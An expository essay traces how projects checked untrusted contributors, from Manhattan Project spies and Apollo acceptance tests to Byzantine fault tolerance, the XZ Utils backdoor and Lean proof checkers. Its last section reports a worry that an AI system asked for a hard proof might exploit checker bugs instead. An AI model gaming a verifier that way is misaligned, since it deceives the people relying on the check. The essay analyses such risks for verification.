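The Joint Committee reviewed security defences in 1951. It observed that the spies had not broken into anything, and concluded that choosing the right people mattered most, ahead of fences and document controls. It also noted that Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell who had disappeared to the Soviet Union in September 1950, had seemed as careful about security rules as Fuchs. This makes choosing the right people difficult, because an officer can't learn much from good behaviour that a spy also has reason to show.

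The committee quoted James Conant, the president of Harvard, who thought that tradition, instruments and "the crowd of witnesses" around a scientist made him almost automatically impartial in the laboratory, whatever he was like outside it. Conant was not writing about spies, but his remark suggests how a disloyal scientist could still do reliable physics.

The committee also reported that no spy was known to have breached American atomic defences since mid-1946. It may have been right, but the Manhattan Project's own historians had made a similar claim about the war years, as Aftergood pointed out, and the committee still listed only Greenglass and Fuchs as proven spies at Los Alamos.

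The British government set up a committee on "positive vetting" in April 1950, a month after Fuchs's trial. Officials had mostly checked files for evidence against a person, but under the new system they would actively investigate whether he was reliable. The government approved the scheme in November for about 1,000 posts. According to the British government's *What's the Context?* (2020), it was partly trying to reassure the Americans, who had suspended talks on atomic cooperation when Fuchs was arrested.

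Better vetting also depended on information reaching the people who needed it. In 1942 the FBI searched Pontecorvo's home in Oklahoma and found Communist books and pamphlets. It told a British office in America, but the details did not reach MI5 until July 1950. Sources still disagree about whether he was a spy. OSTI says he was, while Kassimeris and Price follow his biographer Frank Close, who found no evidence that he had passed on anything before he defected.

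### The cost of suspicion

Genia Peierls, whose family had taken Fuchs in as a lodger, wrote to him in prison that other scientists would now be suspected even by their friends, "because if you could, why not they". She did not know that MI5 was already investigating her husband. MI5 never found evidence against Peierls and believed he was loyal, but in 1957 Harwell withdrew his access to secret papers. Officials told him this was routine. He later discovered that the Americans had objected, and he resigned as a consultant.

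Herbert and Erna Skinner had been Fuchs's closest friends at Harwell. MI5 tapped their telephone and kept a file on them until at least 1953. When Erna's father fell ill in New York and asked to see them, MI5 pressured Herbert to cancel the trip.

The physicist Boris Davison had done nothing wrong either, but his parents lived in the Soviet Union, and MI5 feared that the Soviets might threaten them to make him cooperate. In January 1951 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, decided that Davison was too important to lose and took personal responsibility for keeping him. MI5 opened his letters, questioned his friends and found nothing. It even asked Fuchs, who said Davison was probably the most trustworthy person at Harwell. Churchill's government eased him out in 1953. When Davison left for a job in Canada the next year, Arnold wrote that he hoped Davison would now be left in peace, and an MI5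 officer agreed.

Ronnie Reed, an MI5 officer, observed that the service could sometimes prove that a person was a Soviet agent but never that he was not. To be certain of someone, MI5 would have had to watch him continuously, which Reed thought impracticable. Officials therefore removed people over doubts they could not resolve. By 1964 Britain had moved twelve civil servants and atomic scientists because they were foreign-born, had relatives behind the Iron Curtain, or both. Kassimeris and Price conclude that nobody can know whether the stricter rules kept any spies out.

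The best-known American case was Oppenheimer's. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. A three-man board heard the case the following spring and found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. In June 1954 the Commission agreed, by four votes to one. Much of the evidence about his Communist associations had been in the file that Groves read in 1943. The hearing also dealt with his false account of Chevalier's approach and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the new law. Groves had needed him to direct Los Alamos in 1943, but the government thought it could do without him by 1954. Kassimeris and Price contrast this public ordeal with the British habit of removing people quietly.

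The same kind of suspicion did fall on one real spy, Oscar Seborer. In August 1949, when he was working on sonar for the Navy, his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found that the officials who doubted him were worried about his Communist associations and did not know that he had spied at Los Alamos. A review board overturned the recommendation, and Seborer moved to another Navy job. He resigned in June 1951 and sailed for Europe a month later, with his spying still undiscovered.

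### How long it took, and what worked

The FBI learned about Seborer through Jack Childs, a Communist Party courier who was secretly its informant. In 1955 a party lawyer told Childs that Seborer had been "in New Mexico—you know what I mean". The FBI confirmed Childs's account of this conversation through a microphone in the lawyer's office. The lawyer later wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had handed over the formula for the bomb, then burned the paper.

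| Spy | Began passing secrets | Identified | Delay | First firm lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | By February 1945 | September 1945 | About seven months | A defector |
| Fuchs | Late 1941 | August 1949 | Nearly eight years | Decoded cables |
| Hall | Late 1944 | 1949 or early 1950 | About five years | A decoded cable |
| Greenglass | Winter of 1944–45 | June 1950 | Over five years | Gold's confession and decoded cables |
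| Seborer | Between 1944 and 1946 | 1955 | About ten years | An informant |

May's case was the quickest to solve because a Soviet employee walked out of the embassy with the papers. In the other cases, investigators had to wait until codebreakers could read old telegrams or someone talked. By the time they identified Fuchs, the Soviet Union already had an atomic bomb.

None of these leads came from anyone inspecting the spies' work. Fuchs's 1944 report helped to convict him in a sense, because the FBI used it to connect his name with a cable. Nobody had found a mistake in the report, and its accuracy made no difference to the identification.

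Surveillance worked a little better, as it had with Clarence Hiskey in 1944. But when MI5 watched Fuchs in 1947 and 1949, he was not meeting the Soviets, and MI5 would have had no case without his confession.

These are also only the spies who were eventually found. OSTI lists several sources known only by their cover names, including MAR, a physicist who moved to the Hanford plutonium works in October 1943. In the summer of 1944 a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret papers about the project and hurried away. He was never identified, even by Soviet intelligence, which wanted to recruit him.

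## How the Manhattan Project and Apollo checked parts and calculations

Groves's security agents looked for saboteurs as well as spies. The production plants relied on long chains of delicate processes, in which one stoppage could hold up every later step, so Groves ordered people to report any suspicion of sabotage to him immediately. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, agents investigated every fire, accident and breakdown that had no obvious ordinary cause. The official history, as quoted by FAS, lists about 200 suspected cases of sabotage, twice as many as for espionage, but agents never definitely traced any of the sabotage cases to the enemy.

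Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, agreed with this in a 1965 interview (*General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). He said he knew of no sabotage by enemy agents at Oak Ridge or Hanford, but there had been "some sabotage by disgruntled employees".

### Magnets, nails and a balloon

The most alarming breakdown happened at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium with enormous magnets. The magnets and the separating machines between them stood in large ovals called racetracks. A single experimental machine had run successfully in August 1943, but when workers tested the first magnet coils in the full plant in late October, they found the electrical insulation much poorer than it should have been. Coils shorted out, tanks leaked and welds failed. The plant missed its starting date of 1 November.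 In early December the staff shut down the first racetrack, opened some of the coils and found rust and sediment in the cooling oil.

Groves came to see for himself on 15 December and sent the magnets back to their manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers. Two former FBI agents also went to Oak Ridge to find out whether someone had sabotaged the plant. Ray Smith, Y-12's historian, writes that they found no evidence of sabotage. They stayed until the end of the war, and none of their fellow workers guessed they had been FBI agents.

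The coils probably failed only partly because the manufacturer had not kept them clean enough, the explanation that engineers gave at the time and the National Counterintelligence Center repeats. According to Y-12's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*, the manufacturer rewound the coils with wider spacing, while workers at Oak Ridge removed the plant's own oil pipes, cleaned off the rust and added filters. So the pipes were dirty too, and the original spacing had left little room for dirt. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the trouble to a new technology that nobody had tested in a pilot plant. Groves called the failure inexcusable, then learned that Lawrence had had a similar problem with one of his cyclotrons, which is fairly good evidence that the cause was innocent.

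The second racetrack started up in mid-January 1944, and within a week all its machines had worked, though electrical failures continued. Workers opened one tank that would not hold a vacuum and found a dead mouse inside.

While contractors were building another Oak Ridge plant, inspectors found that someone had driven nails through the rubber covering of vital power cables. Investigators never caught the culprit. They thought the evidence pointed strongly to disgruntled employees, but they could only infer the motive. This was sabotage by any ordinary definition, so the statement that no case led back to an enemy agent does not mean that there was no sabotage.

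Japan did once interrupt production at Hanford, apparently by accident. On 10 March 1945 a Japanese balloon carrying bombs drifted into a power line that supplied the site. The bombs did not go off, but the electrical surge triggered automatic safety devices, which briefly shut down all three reactors. The devices worked without anyone having to know whether the cause was a balloon, a storm or a saboteur.

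All of these investigations began because something had visibly gone wrong. A contributor who made the work slightly worse without causing a breakdown would probably not appear among the 200 cases. The official history was also wrong to be confident about espionage, as Fuchs and the others showed. Its claim about sabotage has better support, because the plants produced their material and the bombs worked, but nobody can rule out that sabotage delayed the project by a few weeks.

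### Checking the calculations

Los Alamos had too little enriched uranium and plutonium to test its theories directly. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how the theorists turned to long numerical calculations and corrected them with whatever measurements the experimenters could make. The experimenters often needed a theorist to explain their results, and when a measurement and a calculation disagreed, somebody had to find out why.

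The theorists also redid other people's calculations. Estimates of how much material a bomb would need had varied considerably before the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer held a conference at Berkeley on whether a bomb was feasible. Robert Serber and two younger physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, derived a more exact equation instead of using the simple theory in the British report, and had a group of people solve it on desk calculators. Their answer was larger than some earlier estimates, but they were confident in it, and within two days the conference considered the basic question settled.

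A "computer" in those days was a person who did calculations. Los Alamos had about a dozen in the spring of 1943, many of them scientists' wives. Mary Frankel, who had degrees in psychology and mathematics, wrote their instructions. By April 1944 the laboratory also had a room of IBM punched-card machines, one of the most advanced installations of its kind, according to *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021).

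The programme for these machines was ready before the machines were, so the theorists tested it by having people carry out the steps. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls a room full of women with desk calculators, each doing one operation and passing a card to the next. They continued until they had found the mistakes in the procedure. This tested the instructions separately from the machines, so the staff had one fewer possible cause to check when a wrong number came out later.

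The soldiers who ran the machines had been punching numbers without knowing what they meant, and finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for. They finished nine problems in the next three months and invented some of the methods themselves. Feynman was impressed by the speed, but accuracy probably improved too, because someone who knows what a number represents can notice when it is absurd.

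Shortly before the Trinity test, the laboratory wanted to know within about a month how much energy the chosen design would release. Feynman ordered his group to work only on that problem. His wife had just died in Albuquerque, and he was away for three days, having driven there in a car borrowed from Fuchs. When he came back, he found cards of several colours going through the machines.

The operators had found a wrong number. They had worked out that in each cycle a mistake affected only the cards near it, so they were recalculating those cards in a small deck while the main deck kept moving. The small deck went round faster and could catch up. Then they found an error in the small deck too, and started a third deck. They told Feynman to leave them alone, he did, and they finished on time.

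This was a good way to deal with slips by people who wanted the right answer. But the operators were checking their own work, so an operator who wanted a wrong answer would have been one of the people looking for errors. The deadline must have left little time for anyone else to repeat the whole calculation.

Fermi once gave Feynman a more independent check. Feynman had a result so complicated that he could not explain it. When he began to describe it, Fermi stopped him before he got to the answer and correctly predicted how it would come out. Feynman could not have misled Fermi about the answer, because Fermi had not heard it. But Fermi still relied on Feynman's description of the problem, and a faulty measurement could still have misled them both.

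### How secrecy nearly caused an accident

Compartmentalization made some mistakes harder to notice. Los Alamos sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the enriched uranium in its samples, but the results kept coming out wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to Oak Ridge to watch. The Army objected that information from Los Alamos should stay at Los Alamos, but eventually allowed the visit.

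Segrè saw workers at the plant wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the enriched material the same way. They said they would. He asked whether it would explode, a danger they had never heard of. The Army knew how much material a bomb required and had reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. It did not know that in water a far smaller quantity could start a nuclear reaction and kill the people nearby. According to Feynman, the Army's first response was that Segrè should have told the workers nothing, because "now they are all upset".

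Oppenheimer had two groups at Los Alamos calculate safe quantities of uranium and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* dates the visit to 1944. Feynman found that conditions were worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed the boxes of uranium stacked in one room but not those on the other side of the wall.

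A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff at Oak Ridge rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were fully informed. Oppenheimer had told him to use the point about responsibility if the plant's technically able people were not at the meeting. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Once the engineers understood the danger, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

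Some months later the engineers asked Feynman to review the new design, which was meant to ensure that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. Feynman could not read the blueprints and was too embarrassed to say so. To find out whether one symbol was a valve, he pointed at it and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told him he was right. He had found a flaw by luck, but only because his question led the people who knew the plant to work through a case they had missed.

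Feynman told these stories about thirty years later and clearly enjoyed telling them. The National Park Service confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, but the conversations rest on his memory. In the published text, he also admires the decimals of 1 divided by 273, but the digits printed are those of 1 divided by 243. Still, the central point doesn't depend on the exact words. The people handling the uranium were best placed to notice the danger, but their employers had deliberately not told them what to look for, so they could miss it without anyone at the plant being dishonest or even careless.

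### Trinity as a test of the whole

Y-12 had shown that a successful test of one unit did not guarantee that a full plant would work. Los Alamos tested the plutonium bomb as a whole at Trinity on 16 July 1945. It did not test the uranium bomb this way, as its design was simpler, and the first one ever exploded was the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Lewis writes that Trinity validated one of the largest computing efforts to date. The test also had the advantage that nobody had to trust the people whose work went into the bomb. But it could reveal only faults that were large enough to notice. The laboratory had expected a much smaller explosion than it got, so a flaw that made the bomb somewhat weaker might have gone unnoticed because the explosion could still have exceeded expectations.

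Trinity also destroyed the bomb it tested. The test gave good reason to believe in the design, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was a different copy, with its own parts and assembly. Workers could inspect that copy and test pieces of it, but they could not test the whole bomb and then use it.

### Apollo before and after the fire

Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969, had to check both a new design and the copies built from it. George Low, in *What Made Apollo a Success?*, distinguishes tests that show on one or a few copies that a design is right from tests that look for manufacturing errors in every copy meant for flight. Engineers call the first qualification tests and the second acceptance tests. In these terms, Trinity was a qualification test.

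Early in the Apollo programme, NASA left the detailed plans for acceptance tests to individual designers. Most components only had to work on a bench at room temperature and survive a short period of vibration. A few experienced suppliers chose to add temperature tests. NASA later acknowledged that the vibration had often been too gentle to reveal bad workmanship.

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed its three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The investigating board thought an electrical arc was the most likely cause but could not identify the exact source. It found deficiencies in design, workmanship and quality control, including in the wiring. Someone had left a wrench socket inside the spacecraft. When the contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft to NASA, 113 significant engineering orders had not been carried out, and nobody knew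 how many other items were still open. The board described careless work and poor records but did not accuse the contractor of deceit.

Low took over the spacecraft programme that April. He later borrowed Eberhard Rees, a manufacturing expert from another NASA centre, to help with North American's problems. *Race with the Decade* lists late deliveries by subcontractors among the worst of them.

### Testing every copy

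The new acceptance tests began with single electronic parts. Suppliers tested each finished component before delivery, and engineers tested it again before installing it in the spacecraft. They then checked the wiring, individual systems, groups of systems and finally the complete spacecraft. At the launch site they repeated the factory tests as closely as they could.

To find bad workmanship, NASA shook components and exposed them to heat and cold. The tests had to be harsh enough to break a badly soldered joint without weakening a good one. In 11,447 vibration tests 5% of the components failed, and in 3,685 temperature tests 10.3% failed. These components had otherwise been ready to install, and more than half of the failures were electrical. Low thought that if the components had failed in flight instead, people would very likely still be waiting for the first Moon landing.

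The acceptance tests sometimes also caught design faults. A component might barely pass its single qualification test, and the weakness would show up only when engineers tested many copies.

These tests relied on the supplier to different degrees. The supplier ran the test before delivery, so NASA had to trust the supplier's report. The second test let NASA's side check for itself, but that test would find only the kinds of fault it was designed to find.

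NASA also stationed inspectors in contractors' factories and required records that tied critical parts to their batches and tests. If one part failed, engineers could look up where the others from the same batch had gone. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970, investigators used the records to trace the tank's history, including its removal from an earlier spacecraft and a short fall in the factory. They also found that the specification for its heater switches had changed years earlier to allow for a higher voltage, but nobody had replaced the switches. The records were honest, but the tank's maker, North American and NASA had all reviewed the documents and missed the mismatch.

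Low was equally strict about changes, since even a small one could invalidate tests that engineers had already done. Between June 1967 and July 1969, his review board met 90 times, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341 of them. It reviewed the technical details of a small piece of plastic for an astronaut's ballpoint pen as closely as those of a new hatch. The contractors' managers sat on the board, which helped it understand the hardware but also meant that much of what it knew about a contractor's work came from that contractor.

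Apollo engineers had to explain what had gone wrong on each flight before the next one, usually within about six weeks. The first five crewed flights produced 116 anomalies, although all five met their objectives. On Apollo 10, for example, a temperature in one of the fuel cells that supplied electricity began to swing up and down. The swings did no harm, but engineers could not be sure they would stay small without knowing the cause. They reproduced the problem on the ground and worked out a procedure to stop it.

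NASA tested the whole rocket too. In 1963 George Mueller, its head of human spaceflight, decided on "all-up testing", meaning that the first launch of the Saturn V Moon rocket would use all of its working stages at once, rather than adding them one flight at a time. The first such flight, Apollo 4, in November 1967, was almost perfect. The second, Apollo 6, had major failures caused by serious defects that had not been apparent on Apollo 4. One defect was a weakness in a small engine fuel line. Ground tests had missed it because ice formed on the cold line and damped its vibration, but in space there was no air to form the ice. Like Trinity, all-up testing did not depend on what any supplier said, but Apollo 6 showed that one successful flight was little evidence that the next would succeed.

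### When the supplier or a worker was dishonest

NASA lost two Earth-observing satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in February 2009 and Glory in March 2011, when the nose cones of their rockets failed to separate. The extra weight kept both rockets from reaching orbit. After the first loss, investigators could not tell which of several possible causes was right. Engineers changed part of the separation system, but the second rocket failed in the same way.

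NASA's launch engineers kept investigating until they traced the failures to aluminium parts that did not meet specifications. Their findings led to investigations by NASA's inspector general and the Department of Justice. In 2019 NASA announced that the manufacturer, Sapa Profiles of Oregon, had falsified thousands of test certificates for hundreds of customers over 19 years. The company agreed to pay $46 million. NASA put the cost of the two lost missions at more than $700 million.

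A customer can reasonably accept a certificate instead of repeating a test if the supplier did the test and reported it truthfully. Here the certificates made the problem harder to find, because they certified that the aluminium was good and gave investigators a reason to look elsewhere first. Both rockets had fallen into the ocean, so the engineers had to reach their conclusion from flight data and later tests.

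The other case was much less costly. In July 2007 NASA announced that a subcontractor's employee had deliberately damaged a computer bound for the International Space Station. The subcontractor had reported damage to a similar computer that was not going into space, which led to an examination of the flight computer. NASA found the damage before launch and said that it was obvious and would not have endangered the crew. The subcontractor's honest report helped NASA find what the employee had done, whereas at Sapa the deception involved the company's own testing, which should have warned its customers.

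### Random faults and chosen faults

Low's acceptance tests worked well on bad solder joints because a worker who makes one by accident does not choose its location or which kinds of test it will pass. Someone who wants a fault to go unnoticed may choose one that the test will miss.

A school exam works in a similar way. Suppose a course has 100 topics and the exam has questions on 20 of them. If a student skips ten topics at random, the chance that at least one of them comes up is about 90%, so the exam is quite a good test of whether he has done the work. But if another student has seen the questions in advance and skips ten topics that are not in the exam, his chance of being caught is zero, and making him take the same exam again would not help.

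The teacher can do better by drawing the 20 topics at random after the students finish studying. The second student then has the same 90% chance of being caught as the first. Similarly, a buyer can pick finished parts at random and test them in a laboratory the supplier doesn't control. But a random draw can't include a topic the teacher forgot to put on the list.

Apollo's failure rates of 5% and 10.3% therefore help estimate how many ordinary manufacturing faults the tests were catching, but they are very weak evidence of how well the same tests would have caught a dishonest supplier. Suppliers had to know what the tests required to build parts that would pass them. Repeating the factory tests at the launch site was a good way to find damage from the journey, but it could not reveal faults that those tests were unable to detect.

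Apollo's designers also protected the crew by including backup equipment. The spacecraft had three fuel cells, and any one of them could supply enough power for the return to Earth. If two parts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. If both contain metal from the same bad batch, the chance of losing both could be close to 1 in 1,000, because whatever breaks one is likely to break the other.

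## How computing came to work with parts it could not trust

If one of Apollo's fuel cells failed, the crew could see that it had stopped supplying power and rely on the others. A faulty computer is harder to guard against, because it may keep giving answers, and it may give different answers to different machines. Around 1980, computer scientists began to design systems that allowed for such faults. They assumed that a faulty part might do anything, including what a clever enemy would choose, instead of trying to predict what it would probably do. NASA and the Army's missile defence command helped pay for some of this research.

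### One liar among three

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the difficulty as a story about an army. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors, who can send any message to anyone. Lamport later wrote that he had first called it the Albanian Generals Problem, but changed the name after a colleague pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might object.

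In the simplest version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who then tell one another what order they received. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The commander and lieutenants represent computers, and "loyal" means working properly.

Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the commander might instead be the traitor and have given the two men different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. If the commander is the traitor, the same reasoning requires the second lieutenant to follow the order he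 received and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three. If the commander lies, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

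In general, agreement despite *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants, so two liars require seven participants and ten require 31. Lamport and colleagues proved this by reducing larger groups to the case of three. If a method worked for 3*f* generals with *f* traitors, three generals could each simulate *f* of them. One traitor would then control only *f* of the simulated generals, so the method would also work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible.

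The rule applies when messages are unsigned, so that a liar can misreport what someone else said. If every general can sign his orders with a signature nobody can forge, three generals can cope with one traitor among them. A commander who sends contradictory orders then exposes himself, because the lieutenants can show each other his signature on both. Signatures limit the traitors' ability to lie.

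Someone also has to decide in advance on *f*, the number of faulty participants to tolerate. The Manhattan Project's security agents knew of no spy at Los Alamos during the war, but historians now count four. The method also only gets the loyal participants to agree with each other, so if a faulty radar supplies bad data, the computers will all use the same bad data.

### Voting and shared mistakes

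Lamport and colleagues knew of only one way to make a computer reliable besides building better parts, which was to have several processors do the same calculation and vote on the result. Voting works well for chips that wear out at different times, but it does not help with mistakes in a program, because every copy contains the same ones. Some engineers therefore proposed having separate teams each write their own version of a program, a method called N-version programming.

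Suppose three versions each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that a particular pair is wrong while the third is right is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. There are three such pairs, and the chance that all three versions are wrong is one in a million. The total is 0.000298, so the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the versions always make their errors together, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, and the second and third versions add cost without making the answer more reliable.

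Even a small proportion of shared errors removes most of the benefit. If a tenth of each version's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as with independent errors. The shared errors cause about four-fifths of these failures.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task. The researchers accepted each of the 27 programs only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

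Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. In more than half of the 1,255 tests, at least three programs failed together, and in two tests eight did.

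The students had not copied each other. Shared failures occurred between the two universities as well as within them. Two programmers had overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Four had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

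Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested one small program and that voting might still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the method were not satisfied, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, went further. It argued that no experiment could establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the arguments for simply assuming independence were too weak.

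AI has made extra versions easy to produce, and researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from several companies. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million further tests, against about 115 expected. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

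Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for the method, and a two-thirds reduction in failures is useful. But if the failures had been independent, an average group of three would have failed less than once in the million tests. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, no better than a typical single program. Someone choosing three programs would probably get a group that never fails, but would have little way of knowing whether he had.

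The two teams also explained the shared failures differently. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults they examined came from an unclear specification. Ron and colleagues used the same specification and traced many of their agents' shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in it. The agents may have made mistakes in different places from the students, but Knight and Leveson may also have judged the specification a little generously because they had rewritten it themselves.

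Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve AI models 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. The figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different programming languages made much less difference than using different models.

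As far as anyone knows, all of these were honest mistakes. Even so, shared mistakes also weaken the protection against liars. Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, a system can tolerate any behavior from up to *f* faulty participants, but a single common cause can make more than *f* of them faulty at once.

### Thompson's lecture

An integrator could read one program carefully instead of comparing several. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and other programs turn it into instructions for the machine. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, discussed the limits of reading in a 1983 lecture, published in August 1984.

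In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson concluded that reading a program's source code is not enough to tell whether it is safe, because the reader also depends on the tools that process the code. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," he said (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He added that the problem extends down to the hardware, and faults become harder to detect at each lower level.

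Nobody who builds anything large can meet Thompson's standard, and neither can the specialists they hire. In his lecture's subtitle, Thompson suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, argued instead that organisations should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. Coffee's advice seems better for a large project. Groves also decided to trust people but had no good way to tell which ones deserved it.

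### The volunteer who maintained XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free software for compressing data, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years an unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. Around the end of 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements, and continued for more than two years. Meanwhile, several people unknown to the project, who may have been working with Jia Tan, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept more help. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the authority to publish new versions.

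In early 2024 Jia Tan published versions of the software that contained a hidden way into the computers running it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March, more or less by chance. While measuring the performance of a database, he noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than expected, and he investigated until he found the cause. The altered versions had mostly reached only test releases of Linux, and the organisations that distribute Linux quickly withdrew them. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person.

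Jia Tan gained access in much the same way as Fuchs, by doing work that an overstretched project needed, but used that access to alter the work rather than copy it. Two years of good contributions were evidence of Jia Tan's skill and patience, but said very little about motive. A background check might have helped, since Collin had never met the person he was relying on, but it would not have been a complete safeguard, because Fuchs had passed one.

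Anyone could also read the software's code, and companies worldwide depended on it. Each could reasonably have assumed that someone else was checking it.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics has the strongest exception to all this. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. The proof's author writes out every step in a language that a computer can follow. A small program called a proof checker then tests each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The test is the same whether the proof comes from a professor, an AI system or someone trying to deceive.

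Lean is the most popular system of this kind among mathematicians. Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and ran to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 an AI system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

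Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is exactly one half. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half.

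Kurchatov's physicists had needed a large programme of experiments and calculations to authenticate the reports from Los Alamos, but computers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis faster. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. By the next day dozens of people had processed the files and got the same result, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

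A checker is a program, so Thompson's warning applies to it too. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean relies on a small trusted core called the kernel, and that its developers recommend also running several other checkers, in the hope that they will not share a bug. Given Knight and Leveson's findings, that can't be taken for granted. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might instead look for a bug to exploit. Breitner had not seen one do this unless explicitly asked to.

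The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless tells users to treat any unreviewed AI-generated proof as possibly malicious. The Lean community exported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a form that could not run code, then ran the checkers on that copy. The checkers were written in different programming languages, so a fault in one set of tools was less likely to affect them all. Two of them, including one Breitner had created, came with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound.

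Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rubinstein, at another university, did the same in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude only helped to run the checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can run them again without it. Using Claude would be a serious weakness if they had asked for its opinion of the proof.

### What people still have to read

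A checker can show that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. According to that theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is at least 3. The example uses "natural numbers" instead, which include zero in Lean. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

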